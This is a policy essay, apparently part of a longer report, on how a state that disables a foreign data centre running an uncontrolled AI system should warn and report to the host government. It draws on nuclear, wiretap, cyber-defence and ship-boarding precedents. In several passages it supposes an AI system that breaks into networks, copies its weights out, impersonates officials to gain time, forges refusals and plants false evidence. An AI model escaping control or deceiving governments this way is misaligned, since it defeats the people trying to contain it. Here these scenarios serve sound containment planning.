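Norway gave much more notice than Iran and still frightened nuclear-armed Russia. About a month ahead, its Foreign Ministry wrote to tell the countries in the region that Norway would launch scientific rockets in January and February 1995. On 25 January, a large research rocket, the Black Brant XII, took off from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) says that Russian officers at the Olenegorsk radar station saw what looked like a four-stage missile. Its altitude and distance closely matched those of a Trident II, which American submarines carry. During the flight of about 20 minutes, President Boris Yeltsin, his defence minister and his chief of staff activated the briefcases through which they could have ordered a nuclear attack.

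The Nuclear Museum thinks a bureaucratic error most likely kept Norway's message from reaching Russian officials, and the radar crews never heard about the launch. Someone may instead have filed the letter, but nobody noticed that this rocket would be much bigger than earlier ones. More than 600 had flown from the same site, so another launch would not have seemed worth reporting.

These two explanations call for different remedies. If the letter got lost, A needs a more direct way to reach the officer watching the screen. If people read it and didn't think it mattered, A needs to put the unusual fact in the first sentence. Either way, Norway's month of lead time didn't help a radar crew with a few minutes to identify an object. The crisis passed while relations between Russia and the West were fairly good, and accounts differ on how close Yeltsin came to ordering anything.

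The more people a message must pass through, the less likely it is to arrive. Suppose it passes through four people, each with a 95% chance of passing it on correctly and in time. It then arrives about 81% of the time, compared with 95% for a single handover. If A instead uses two separate routes of four people each, at least one message arrives about 97% of the time, which may be why Iran used two channels. But the second route adds little if both end with the same night clerk.

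### Delivering the message

A needs to reach someone who can hold back H's armed forces and someone who can send police to the data centre. These are usually different people, so two of A's officials should speak to them at the same time. A should find out beforehand where both will be, and time the action for when they are awake. An embassy can request an appointment on a routine subject, much as Ralston arranged a dinner. If no minister is available, calling the duty officer at H's military command centre is probably better than leaving a message for the foreign minister, because that officer will hear the first alarms.

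A needs a channel that the AI system can't read and that A's own action won't break. Email and messaging apps are poor choices if the system may have got into the operator's network or a ministry's. Many governments also rent commercial computers, so cutting the AI system's cable might also cut off H's interior ministry and prevent it from receiving A's explanation. A printed letter delivered by the ambassador avoids both problems, as long as the ambassador is already in the building where it will be handed over.

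H also has to be sure who is speaking. In June 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, according to a State Department cable that journalists obtained. An AI system trying to gain time could do the same. It could call H posing as A and say that the emergency was over, or call A posing as H and say that the machines were off.

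A can best prove its identity by sending an envoy whom H's officials already know to tell them in person. A code word that the two governments exchanged on paper would also work. If A has neither, then just before the link drops it can name the building and the exact minute of the outage, which few impostors could do. But this proves only that the caller knew about the operation, and an AI system that caused the outage itself would know the same details, so A should combine it with other proof.

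The message itself can be short. In the invented case, A's ambassador might say:

> I speak for the government of A. At 14:02 we cut the outside connection of the data centre on Harbour Road. An AI system that nobody controls is running there and has broken into other organisations' computers. We have done nothing else in your country, and none of our forces are moving. We want the connection to stay down for 48 hours while your engineers check the machines. Please send police to the doors now and let nobody remove a drive. A hospital uses the same building and needs your help. You can confirm this by calling our embassy on its usual number.

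This takes less than a minute to read aloud, or about two with an interpreter, so the ambassador should also hand over a copy in H's language. The sentence about scope may matter most, because H may lean towards aggressive action if it doesn't know whether more attacks are coming, as the players in RAND's exercise did. H can check part of that sentence immediately by looking at its radar and asking whether any other data centre has failed. The sentence therefore has to be true, because if a second site fails an hour later, H will have no reason to believe A's next message.

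A should choose a duration it can keep to and say what would shorten it, because an open-ended disconnection looks more like a blockade. The message doesn't need to explain how A cut the connection, and the evidence can wait for the fuller report after the action.

When H calls A back, it should dial a number that it already has, because an impostor would supply one that an accomplice answers. The number also has to be staffed outside office hours, which an embassy switchboard that closes at five would not be. The person who answers for A needs the authority to make decisions, with an interpreter and an engineer on hand. H may ask A to reconnect the hospital, for instance, or offer to shut down the AI machines itself, and A can use the same call to ask for H's consent to the next steps.

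### Channels that exist in 2026

Most pairs of governments have embassies but no hotline. Since May 2024 they have also had a United Nations directory of contact points for serious cyber incidents, in which more than 100 states have listed diplomatic or technical contacts. Before the directory opened, UNIDIR (2023), the UN's institute for disarmament research, studied similar directories elsewhere. It recommended requesting regular updates, because contact details go out of date, and noted that a few secretariats run "ping" tests, which measure how long a contact takes to answer a test message.

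The UN also ping-tests its directory about twice a year, but no published results appear to show how many contacts answer within minutes. Someone who replies the next morning may be useful after an ordinary data theft but no use to A. A test is also easier than a real warning, since the person who answers it doesn't have to wake a minister. A could use the directory to find H's technical contact, but it should call that person on a quiet day first to see how quickly they respond.

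The channels between Washington and Moscow are much better tested. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. Lawfare recounts that Soviet diplomats in Washington had to hand messages to a telegraph runner. Operators test the hotline every hour by sending messages over it. The two countries also have Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which date from a 1987 agreement and pass on arms-control notices around the clock.

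Russia used that second channel on 21 November 2024, before it fired a new type of missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it sent the notice 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving a brief warning. Although the missile could have carried nuclear warheads, the United States didn't mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. This is encouraging for A, because the two governments were deeply hostile and the notice was short. But both sides have handled launch notices routinely for decades, and a message that A has just disconnected one of the host's data centres would not be routine.

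A government may also refuse a call even when the line works. On 4 February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers. China declined, and its defence ministry later said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for one. An angry H might refuse too, which is another reason to have an ambassador ready to deliver the message in person.

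The United States and China have since agreed to create a channel for AI. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the Trump administration's name for AI, super intelligence. China's State Council confirmed the plan but wrote "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that the two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

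Little is known about how the AI channel would operate. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither government has announced a test of the channel.

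The channel's stated purpose doesn't quite match A's either. Bessent spoke of a government reporting incidents that involve its own models, not an operation against a data centre in the other country. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, which is voluntary and has no enforcement or verification. H would have no obligation to believe or answer a message sent through it.

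Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, has a more basic doubt about copying the nuclear centres. Those centres pass on information about weapons that governments themselves hold, whereas companies hold the most advanced AI, and some of the 2026 break-ins became public only because the companies reported them. This weakness affects A's message less than most, because A knows what it has just done. But H may have to ask the operator what is running in the building before it can reply, and the operator may be the party A least wants involved.

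Regular use would help with some of this. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published by logogram, proposes limiting the channel to technical information and keeping it "operationally warm" with frequent exchanges outside emergencies. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise calls for Washington and Beijing to talk regularly. Operators who exchange a message every week know each other's procedures and would notice if an impostor got them wrong. They would still have to reach someone with the power to stop a military response, and a channel confined to engineers might take as long to do that as Norway's letter did.

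## Telling the host afterwards

State A may fear that even a call during the action would give someone time to interfere. In that case, it can wait until no one in H can save the AI system, and then explain itself.

How long A can wait before telling H depends on the method. If A only cuts the outward link, it still needs H's police to stop anyone from carrying out a drive, so waiting makes it more likely that the weights escape. If A wipes the disks, it can call H a minute or a week later without that risk. Telling H afterwards therefore suits destruction best, but destruction is also the step A will find hardest to justify without having asked H first.

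A may be able to avoid this problem if the data centre encrypts its disks, as many do. Nobody can read an encrypted disk without a digital key. With deep enough access to the AI machines, A could copy the key, delete it from the site, and force a restart to clear the readable weights from memory. Anyone who then took a drive would have only scrambled data, and A could later give the key to H's government. This works only if the operator has no spare key elsewhere, and careful operators usually keep one.

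Waiting until the operation is over to tell H is easiest to defend when the operation takes a while. If A needs 40 minutes to work through 200 machines, a call to H at the start leaves the operator and the AI system most of that time to respond. A may also not know at first which country it is acting in, because cloud workloads can move between regions. Neither reason justifies waiting if H can see the action on its radar, or if a patient's treatment depends on the building. Then A needs to tell someone earlier, even if A withholds part of the plan.

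### The European rule on wiretaps

The European Union has the most developed rules on telling another state about an operation that doesn't need its help. Police in one member state can often tap a telephone in another from their own country. Article 31 of the 2014 directive on the European Investigation Order, the EU's system for gathering criminal evidence across borders, sets out their duty to notify the other state.

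Under the directive's chapter on *Interception of Telecommunications*, a state that orders a tap knowing that the target is or will be in another member state must notify that state before the tap starts. If it finds out only later, it must notify the other state immediately, even if the tap has ended.

The European Union's *Directive 2014/41/EU* (2014) provides a standard form for notifying another state of interception that "will be, is or has been carried out". The form has to give that state's authority enough information to judge whether it would have authorised the same tap in a similar domestic case. If it would not have, the authority has 96 hours from receiving the form to object. It can require the tap to stop, and can forbid the use of material already collected or set conditions on its use. The article on notification doesn't require the intercepting state to wait for an answer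 before it starts listening.

In the hypothetical case, A knows which building the AI system is in, so under this rule it would have to notify H beforehand. Article 31 allows later notice because a state may not know where its target is. It makes no exception for a state that knows but fears a leak. A could cite Article 31 in support of later notice only if, for example, the system moved into H while A was already acting against it elsewhere.

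According to the European Judicial Network's *Revision of the Eurojust Regulation and EIO Directive proposed*, the European Commission proposed a revised directive in June 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to examine it. The proposal would keep the 96-hour limit but let the notified state take up to 96 hours more if its own procedures require it. That state could also ask for more information and demand that material be deleted. An office that received a notice by mistake would have 24 hours to pass it to the right one. If nobody objected in time, the wiretap could continue for the period stated in the notice.

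Another article in the proposal is closer to A's situation. It covers officers who are watching a suspect who then crosses a border, leaving no time for a formal request. They could carry on, but their authorities would have to notify the other state immediately after the crossing, by any appropriate means. A formal order would have to follow within 48 hours and explain why it couldn't have come sooner. The officers would have to obey the other state's instructions and stop if it told them to. Each member state would need an office that can process urgent notices at any hour.

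This is a good pattern for A to follow in a late message, with a short notice at once and written reasons within two days. But the officers could only watch and record, without using coercive powers or entering private premises, and disabling someone's computers is much more forceful than following a car.

### EncroChat

The EU Court of Justice had to decide what Article 31 requires after French police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted telephone service popular with criminals. In spring 2020, with authorisation from a court in Lille, investigators loaded spying software onto EncroChat's server in Roubaix, in northern France, and it reached customers' phones disguised as an update. Partouche and Berthélémy (2024) report that investigators collected millions of messages from 32,000 users in 122 countries, including nearly 4,600 in Germany. More than 6,500 arrests and 3,800 legal proceedings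 followed.

German police collected the data on German users from a server at Europol, the EU's police agency, according to eucrim's *ECJ Ruled in EncroChat Case*. Prosecutors in Frankfurt then asked France for permission to use the data. A Berlin court trying a man for drug offences doubted that this was lawful and referred questions to the Court of Justice.

On 30 April 2024, the European Court of Justice ruled in case C-670/22 that breaking into phones to collect messages, traffic data and locations counts as interception, so the state where the user is must receive notice. Computer Weekly's *European Court of Justice ruling on EncroChat* quotes the German defence lawyer Christian Lödden as saying that France had never formally notified Germany or other member states.

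German officials may have known about the operation anyway. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, had briefed the countries concerned by video on 9 March 2020, before the software reached the phones. But briefing investigators doesn't give the authority that could refuse a chance to do so. A might make a similar mistake if it told a friendly police chief in H and later claimed to have informed the government.

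The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *EncroChat* (2024) explains that notice under Article 31 is also meant to protect the rights of the people whose phones the police are reading, not only the notified state's sovereignty. This suggests that the hospital, the bank and even the operator have an interest in a proper report from A, whatever H's ministers think of the operation.

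A prosecution can still succeed without the notice. National courts must disregard evidence obtained in breach of the directive if the defendant can't comment on it effectively and it is likely to weigh heavily in the findings of fact. This is a fairly mild penalty for a police force that has already made thousands of arrests. It would be milder still for A, which wants to stop a machine and may never need to convict anyone.

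### An objection can't undo an outage

If Germany objects to a French wiretap, a court can exclude the recordings and put the defendant roughly where he would have been without them. A court cannot undo the harm in the same way if H objects after A has disabled a data centre, because the hospital will already have lost its computers for a day and cancelled operations.

The deadlines are also too long. A wiretap leaves the telephone working, so if the host takes four days to object, the user loses some privacy but no service. Suppose A disconnects the site for 48 hours. If H has 96 hours to object, it could meet the deadline and still object two days after the outage ended. With the extension in the Commission's proposal, it would have eight days. H would need to be able to object within an hour or so, and A would need someone on duty who could reconnect the hospital.

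A also needs a different rule from the proposed directive's, which lets a tap continue if nobody objects. H's officials may be silent because the outage has cut them off or because they are still looking for the right ministry. A would do better to promise that everything except the AI machines will come back at a stated time unless H asks for a longer disconnection.

The test of a "similar domestic case" may give no answer either. Most EU countries have detailed rules on when police may tap a telephone, but few governments have rules on shutting down an AI system. British legislators were still proposing such powers in September 2026. H's lawyers might find no law that would have allowed or forbidden A's action. Unlike France and Germany, A and H also have no common court to settle the point.

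H's objection can still have some effect if A has done only things it can reverse. H could require A to return a key, restore a connection or delete data it took from the disks. Once A has wiped the weights, H's objection can only affect compensation and what happens next time.

### Japan's law on foreign servers

Japan has passed a law for operations much closer to A's. Parliament approved it on 16 May 2025, and since 1 October 2026 the police and the armed forces have been allowed to enter a server that an attack comes from and neutralise it before it does damage, according to TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). Someone in the government compared this power to the ability to strike an enemy's bases. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an* that later in October the government announced it wanted to disable the computers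 behind a growing number of attacks.

Japan's National Security Council, which brings together the prime minister and senior ministers, discusses the policy for every operation against foreign computers, according to its guideline on using the new powers, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025). A typical case would be a response to one group's repeated attacks on Japan's infrastructure. The cabinet's cyber office then divides the work between the police and the armed forces. The armed forces can join the police only if the prime minister orders it after a cabinet decision.

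The police or the armed forces must also consult the foreign minister and get approval from an independent oversight commission. In an emergency, the police may act first and notify the commission afterwards, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's summary of the bill, *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*. The summary mentions no such exception for consulting the foreign minister, so Japan's diplomats should hear of an operation abroad even when the commission has not yet approved it.

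Japan's guideline requires notice to the computer's administrator but lists no duty to inform the government of the country where the computer is. Under Europe's wiretap rule, the intercepting state notifies the other state but not the target. Japan's approach makes sense for a hijacked server, because the owner is a victim and can clean it. But if the administrator operates a dangerous AI system and wants to keep it, A should tell the government first.

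Japan can still tell a host if it wants to, and its own advisers have given it reasons to. The Cabinet Secretariat's summary of an expert meeting held before the bill, *テーマ別会合「アクセス・無害化措置」（第１回）議論の概要*, records the view that cooperation with the country hosting the relay is important because attackers route their traffic through other countries and it is hard to be certain which state is behind an attack. Yamaguchi (2025), in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a paper from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, warns that some states may consider such an operation a breach of their sovereignty. He thinks Japan could justify it as a countermeasure or on grounds of necessity, and recommends publishing some information so that Japan can defend its actions to other governments.

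The Government of Japan accepts the plea of necessity on the conditions in Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles. If Japan relied on this plea, the host could ask why Japan had not requested a shutdown. Approval from a commission in Tokyo would show that Japan had been careful, but it wouldn't explain why Japan had not made that request.

### The raid on bin Laden's compound, 2011

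In the early hours of 2 May 2011, American commandos flew by helicopter from Afghanistan to a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where they killed Osama bin Laden and four other people. They were on the ground for about 40 minutes, less than two kilometres from Pakistan's main military academy.

The United States had told Pakistan nothing. Leon Panetta, the director of the CIA, told *Time* that working with the Pakistanis could have jeopardised the mission because "they might alert the targets". This fear looked reasonable a few weeks later, when the CIA gave Pakistan information about two bomb factories near the Afghan border and the militants left before Pakistani troops arrived. American officials suspected a tip-off, which Pakistan's army angrily denied.

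John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that in 2011 the United States contacted Pakistan only after all its people and aircraft had left Pakistani airspace. By then Pakistan had started to scramble fighters without knowing whose helicopters it was looking for. When the United States fired missiles across Pakistan in 1998, an American general was sitting beside the head of Pakistan's army to explain them. Nobody did this in 2011, and the Americans depended on getting out before the fighters found them.

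After the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior American officer, telephoned General Ashfaq Kayani, the head of Pakistan's army. According to Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012), Kayani wanted the Americans to go public quickly because Pakistanis needed to understand what had happened. A host that learns late may care less about the missing warning than about being able to explain the event to its own people quickly.

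Cooperation suffered for more than a year. Pakistan's parliament condemned the raid, and the army sent home most of the American soldiers training its troops. Pakistan arrested people who had helped the CIA, including Shakil Afridi, a doctor who had run a vaccination campaign near the house to help find bin Laden. In July the United States held back about $800 million in military aid. But Pakistan let American investigators question bin Laden's widows, so contact between the two governments never stopped completely.

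It is hard to say how much of this came from the lack of notice. Relations were already poor, because a CIA contractor had shot two men dead in Lahore that January. The worst break came in November, when American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at the border and Pakistan closed NATO's supply routes for seven months. Pakistan would probably have objected to foreign commandos even with an hour's notice. But the raid embarrassed its army in two ways, by showing that bin Laden had lived beside the academy and that foreign helicopters could come and go unnoticed. An earlier call could have lessened the second embarrassment.

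The secrecy of the bin Laden raid was easier to justify than A's would be. Bin Laden was one man in one house, and the commandos took his body and computers with them, so they needed almost nothing from Pakistan that night. A can't take a data centre away, so it needs H's engineers to search the disks and look for copies on the same day that H learns what A has done.

### What the report should contain, and by when

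A should write most of the report before it acts, while its officials have time to check it. Otherwise they will have to write it during a crisis, when H's government is already calling them.

A should first call H as soon as it has finished, or when H starts looking for a culprit, if that is earlier. In the invented case, H's ministers may hear of the outage after about ten minutes, so that is a sensible limit for the call. A should send any information that patients or other networks depend on within the hour. It can take longer to send the evidence, and the 48 hours in the European surveillance proposal seem about right. If A claims self-defence, it must also report to the UN Security Council, but that report is too public and too general to replace these messages to H.

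| Part of the report | What it should tell H | Deadline in the example |
|---|---|---|
| What A disabled | Which machines, at what time, with what effect, and anything A left behind in the network | First call, with a written list within an hour |
| How to restore service | How to bring back the hospital and the bank, what must stay off, and who holds any keys | Hospital in the first call, the rest within an hour |
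| Continuing danger | Suspected copies, stolen passwords, and how to recognise the weights file | Within an hour, with updates |
| Evidence | What the system did, how A identified the building, what A is unsure of, and why it didn't ask first | 48 hours |
| Compensation | Where to send a claim, what A will pay for, and how soon | An offer within 48 hours, first payments within days |

A has to tell H exactly what it left in the network, listing each program and account it used, even if that gives away a method it hoped to use again. If H's engineers find an unfamiliar program and can't tell whether it belongs to A or to the AI system, they may have to rebuild machines that nobody had touched.

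The hospital and the bank should be back online before anyone restarts the AI machines. A can help H look for copies by giving it a fingerprint of the weights file, a short code computed from its contents. Engineers can then search other disks for an identical file without seeing the weights. A compressed or altered copy would have a different fingerprint, so a copy may exist even if the search finds nothing.

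A can pay compensation without admitting that it broke the law. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and later agreed to pay $28 million for the building. The money didn't persuade China that the bombing was a mistake. A should still pay the hospital early and without asking H to give up its legal claims, because a hospital that has hired emergency staff can't wait for two governments to agree on who was right.

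### How a later report fails

H may find out before A tells it. Suppose H's investigators have a 10% chance in each hour of tracing the operation to A. They would then have a 34% chance of tracing it within four hours and a 92% chance within a day. During the Abbottabad raid, a local computer consultant, Sohaib Athar, complained on Twitter about a helicopter, and the commandos left part of a wrecked one behind. Once H has traced the operation itself, A's report looks like a confession, much as India's explanation of its stray missile did when it came after Pakistan had told the press.

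A's silence could do more harm if H blames the wrong country. H's generals might decide that a hostile neighbour carried out the operation and move troops to that border, endangering a state that had no part in it. A therefore can't safely wait to see how H reacts before deciding whether to admit responsibility. Someone in A's government should have orders to call H at a fixed time, whether or not the operation has succeeded.

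A prompt report can also be too vague. If A says only "We acted against a digital threat," H's engineers learn nothing they can use and its generals have to guess the rest. But a rushed report can be wrong. The day after the raid, Brennan described bin Laden as taking part in a firefight. A day later the White House said that he had been unarmed. The correction gave people who already doubted the Americans another reason to doubt them. If A doesn't yet know whether a copy exists, it would do better to say so than to promise that none does.

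Some evidence may be too secret to hand over. France treated its EncroChat software as a defence secret, so defendants could not examine how it had collected the messages used against them. A could let a few of H's experts read the logs at A's embassy, or tell them what they should find on the disks and let them look for it. Checking the disks would be better, because H would not have to trust anything A gave it. If A has wiped the disks, it has destroyed the evidence most likely to convince H that there was a dangerous AI system.

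## Agreeing on notice before an emergency

State A and state H can settle much of this before anyone has found a dangerous AI system. An operator who reads an agreement covering every data centre in H learns only that its machines might be disconnected one day, not which data centre A will target or when. If H also consents in the agreement to a particular kind of action, A doesn't breach H's sovereignty by taking it.

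An agreement can also make the host more likely to cooperate. Suppose a treaty and regular drills raised the chance of cooperation from 50% to 90%. In the decision model, an hour's warning at a site with a cap on outward traffic would then give A about an 86% chance of stopping the system, instead of 70%. The 90% is a guess, and it is unlikely to apply to a government that wants to shelter such a system, which probably wouldn't sign. Some operators would also respond to the treaty by keeping a spare copy of their weights in a country that hadn't joined.

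### How much delay an agreement can allow

Most agreements of this kind give the other side some time to respond. In the worst case, someone at the operator hears of A's request at once and spends the whole delay sending out the weights. The delay is therefore safe only if the AI machines' outward connection is too slow to carry a usable copy in that time:

fastest safe speed in bits per second = 8 × smallest dangerous file in bytes ÷ agreed delay in seconds.

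The table applies this to the compressed, half-terabyte version of the weights in the invented case.

| Agreed delay | Fastest safe outward speed | Complete copies that could leave over the open 10-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.7 gigabits per second | 1 |
| 1 hour | 1.1 gigabits per second | 9 |
| 2 hours | 560 megabits per second | 18 |
| 4 hours | 280 megabits per second | 36 |
| 12 hours | 93 megabits per second | 108 |

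The longer delays come from existing treaties, which set two and four hours for boarding ships and twelve for chemical weapons inspections. A freighter in mid-ocean can't get far in two hours, but model weights can be copied elsewhere in that time. If A and H want to borrow rules from these treaties, they also have to agree on a cap on the data rate of AI machines in ordinary times. Twelve hours would be too long even with a cap of 100 megabits per second.

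### A host that disconnects the site itself

H could promise to cut off the AI machines at any site within, say, 30 minutes of a proper request. A would not enter H's networks and so would need no legal excuse, and H's engineers could keep the hospital connected. Under the American ship-boarding agreements, a country that receives a request can likewise choose to search the ship with its own officers.

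H can keep this promise only if its law allows it to give the order and the operator can obey. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large American developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models. A separate bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran would give developers seven days to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If the United States were the host, it could therefore receive a foreign request to disconnect a system before the American developer had reported the incident.

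A dishonest host could treat the request as a tip-off, save a copy of the weights and then disconnect the site on time, so that it appeared to A to have kept its promise. To make this harder, the agreement could oblige H to record how much data the AI machines send out and to show A the total for the week before the disconnection. The record wouldn't reveal a copy saved to a portable drive.

A could also abuse the promise, for example by asking H to disconnect a competitor's model the week it launches. The US State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with the Bahamas* (2008) contains a partial remedy. The state that asked for a boarding must offer "effective recourse" for losses if its grounds prove unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify the measures.

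Let B be the benefit to A of stopping a real uncontrolled system, F the payment A makes for a false alarm, and q the chance that the alarm is true. An honest A should make the request only if qB is greater than (1 − q)F, or equivalently if q is greater than F ÷ (B + F). If F is a quarter of B, A needs to be more than 20% sure. The payment discourages requests based on a rumour, but a rich government might still pay F to spoil a rival's launch, so the agreement would also need to limit the number of requests.

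### Silence as consent

In December 2002 a Spanish frigate stopped the *So San*, a Cambodian-registered freighter, in the Arabian Sea. The boarding party found 15 North Korean ballistic missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen protested that it had ordered them, and the United States let the ship go because it had no clear authority to seize the cargo. In *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, Ahlström (2005) describes the episode as an important impetus for the initiative, which President Bush announced in May 2003 to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

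A state that wants to board a foreign ship in international waters normally needs permission from the flag state, the country whose flag the ship flies. To get an answer quickly, the United States negotiated agreements with countries that have large ship registers, starting with Liberia. Liberia had about 1,500 ocean-going ships on its register, second only to Panama's nearly 5,000, according to *Proliferation Security Initiative Advances* (Boese 2004).

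| Flag state | Signed | Time to answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | February 2004 | 2 hours | The United States may presume consent |
| Panama | May 2004 | 2 hours | The United States may presume consent |
| Marshall Islands | August 2004 | 4 hours | The United States may board and search |
| Belize | August 2005 | 2 hours | The United States must ask why, and may board if it can't reach anyone |
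| Bahamas | August 2008 | 2 hours to confirm the ship's nationality | No rule that silence is consent |

A rule that treats silence as consent avoids the ban on presuming consent, because the host state has said in advance what its silence will mean. The host state can still refuse. Even Liberia decides case by case, and the rule helps only when the responsible office is slow to respond or doesn't respond at all.

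When a deadline starts and whether it can be extended matter as much as the number of hours. In the agreements with Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the time starts when the flag state acknowledges the request, so it may never start if the responsible office doesn't acknowledge it. The US State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005) allows up to two hours for the acknowledgement and two more for the answer. Belize may also ask for more time, with no stated limit.

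Under the US State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004), an unanswered request lets American officers inspect a ship's papers, question the people on board and search for weapons, but they need explicit permission to detain the ship. An AI agreement could similarly let A cut the outward link if H doesn't answer, but require H's explicit approval before A wipes the disks.

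The biggest difference is that these agreements apply in international waters, where the flag state has legal authority over the ship but no territory to defend. A data centre is on H's own land, next to H's hospitals, so H would give up far more by agreeing to treat silence as consent. The Marshall Islands and Belize kept this distinction in their agreements, which leave each country free to authorise action in its own territory but don't grant that authority in advance.

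A could abuse a silence rule by sending its request at 3 a.m. on a public holiday, or while H's ministries are dealing with a flood. The ship agreements try to prevent this by requiring contact points that can respond at any time. An AI system with access to a ministry's email might also send a refusal, or a request for more time, in H's name, so H has to prove its identity when it answers, as A does when it asks.

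H could answer faster if it authorised its telecoms regulator or a private company to approve disconnections. MarineLink, a shipping news site, reports a similar arrangement in Liberia, where LISCR, the company that runs the ship register, can consent to a boarding as the state's agent. But a company that earns its fees from data centres might be reluctant to approve a disconnection, and a clerk on night duty at the regulator might approve every request.

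### Short notice by treaty

Another approach is to fix the notice in a treaty and remove the right to refuse. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have accepted this for challenge inspections, which give a suspected state at least 12 hours' warning. According to *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, the treaty's Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The council has 41 members, so H would need 31 votes to stop one.

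This makes the inspection hard to block but slow to begin. The inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive at the border to let them into the site, for a total of five days. Meanwhile, it has to record the vehicles that leave. That makes sense at a chemical plant, where a lorry is the obvious way to remove evidence. For model weights, the equivalent would be to cut the site's outbound network connection when the notice arrives and search people as they leave.

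An AI treaty could instead fix the notice at ten minutes, if the AI machines had a strict cap. H would also benefit when a data centre failed without warning, because A's promise never to act without notice would give H's generals some reason to look for another culprit. They would be right only as long as A kept its word, and a single secret operation would destroy the value of the promise.

The state that requests an inspection could use it to look for trade secrets, and the inspected state could use the notice to remove evidence. The council's 41 members could also leak. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one leaks is about 88%. An AI treaty would do better to let a council review the request after the disconnection.

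Another risk is that governments won't use the procedure. No member appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the chemical attack at Douma in April 2018. Instead, they bombed Syrian sites a week after the attack. A government in a hurry may likewise ignore an AI procedure, even if its own diplomats spent years negotiating it.

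### Isolation before explanation

A and H could also agree to disconnect first and talk afterwards. A would send a prearranged code and the address of the site, without giving reasons. H's duty engineer would cut the AI machines' outside connection within minutes, and police would go to the site's entrances. A would then have an hour to give H's government the full explanation. The connection would come back after six hours unless H decided to keep it down.

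By the time anyone in H knew enough to want to save the weights, it would be too late to move them over the network. In the 3FN case, an American court likewise had data centres disconnect the company before hearing its side. H would keep control of the switch, and a mistake would interrupt AI service for six hours.

As part of an agreement made in advance, H could also require data centres to put AI machines on a separate connection, so that isolating them doesn't affect the hospital or the bank. Without one, an engineer with ten minutes to act may have to choose between cutting off everyone and cutting off nobody.

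Drills could disguise an emergency disconnection. Suppose H cuts the AI machines' connection for ten minutes at a random time each month, for a total of two hours of lost service a year. The operator can't tell at first whether an outage is a drill or an emergency. A system waiting for a sign of danger before copying itself would get no useful sign from the outage, though an operator who found drills suspicious might make a copy before the first one. The drills also give the engineers practice.

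This design is dangerous because A doesn't have to justify itself until the machines are offline. A could disconnect H's AI services just before an attack, or during trade talks to show what it can do. H's own government could disconnect an operator it dislikes and blame a secret request from A. A criminal who had stolen the code, or an AI system that planted false evidence against a rival system, could cause the same outage. H could reduce these risks by limiting A to two unexplained requests a year, reconnecting the machines if the explanation is late, and publishing each request after a month.

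### What the AI proposals say about notice

Existing proposals for AI emergencies deal mainly with companies' reports to their own governments. In its message, A would instead be telling another government about A's own operation.

In RAND's 2025 report, Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that developers prepare rapid containment measures and that governments track computing resources and coordinate better across borders. A and H could use a shared definition to decide which requests are legitimate. But the recommendations don't cover what a government should tell a host before acting on its territory, or whether it may act there.

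*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first appeared November 2025) finds that Chinese authorities now take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official Chinese guidelines for generative AI services divide the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and grade incidents by four levels of severity. The paper concentrates on prevention and monitoring, which it compares to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

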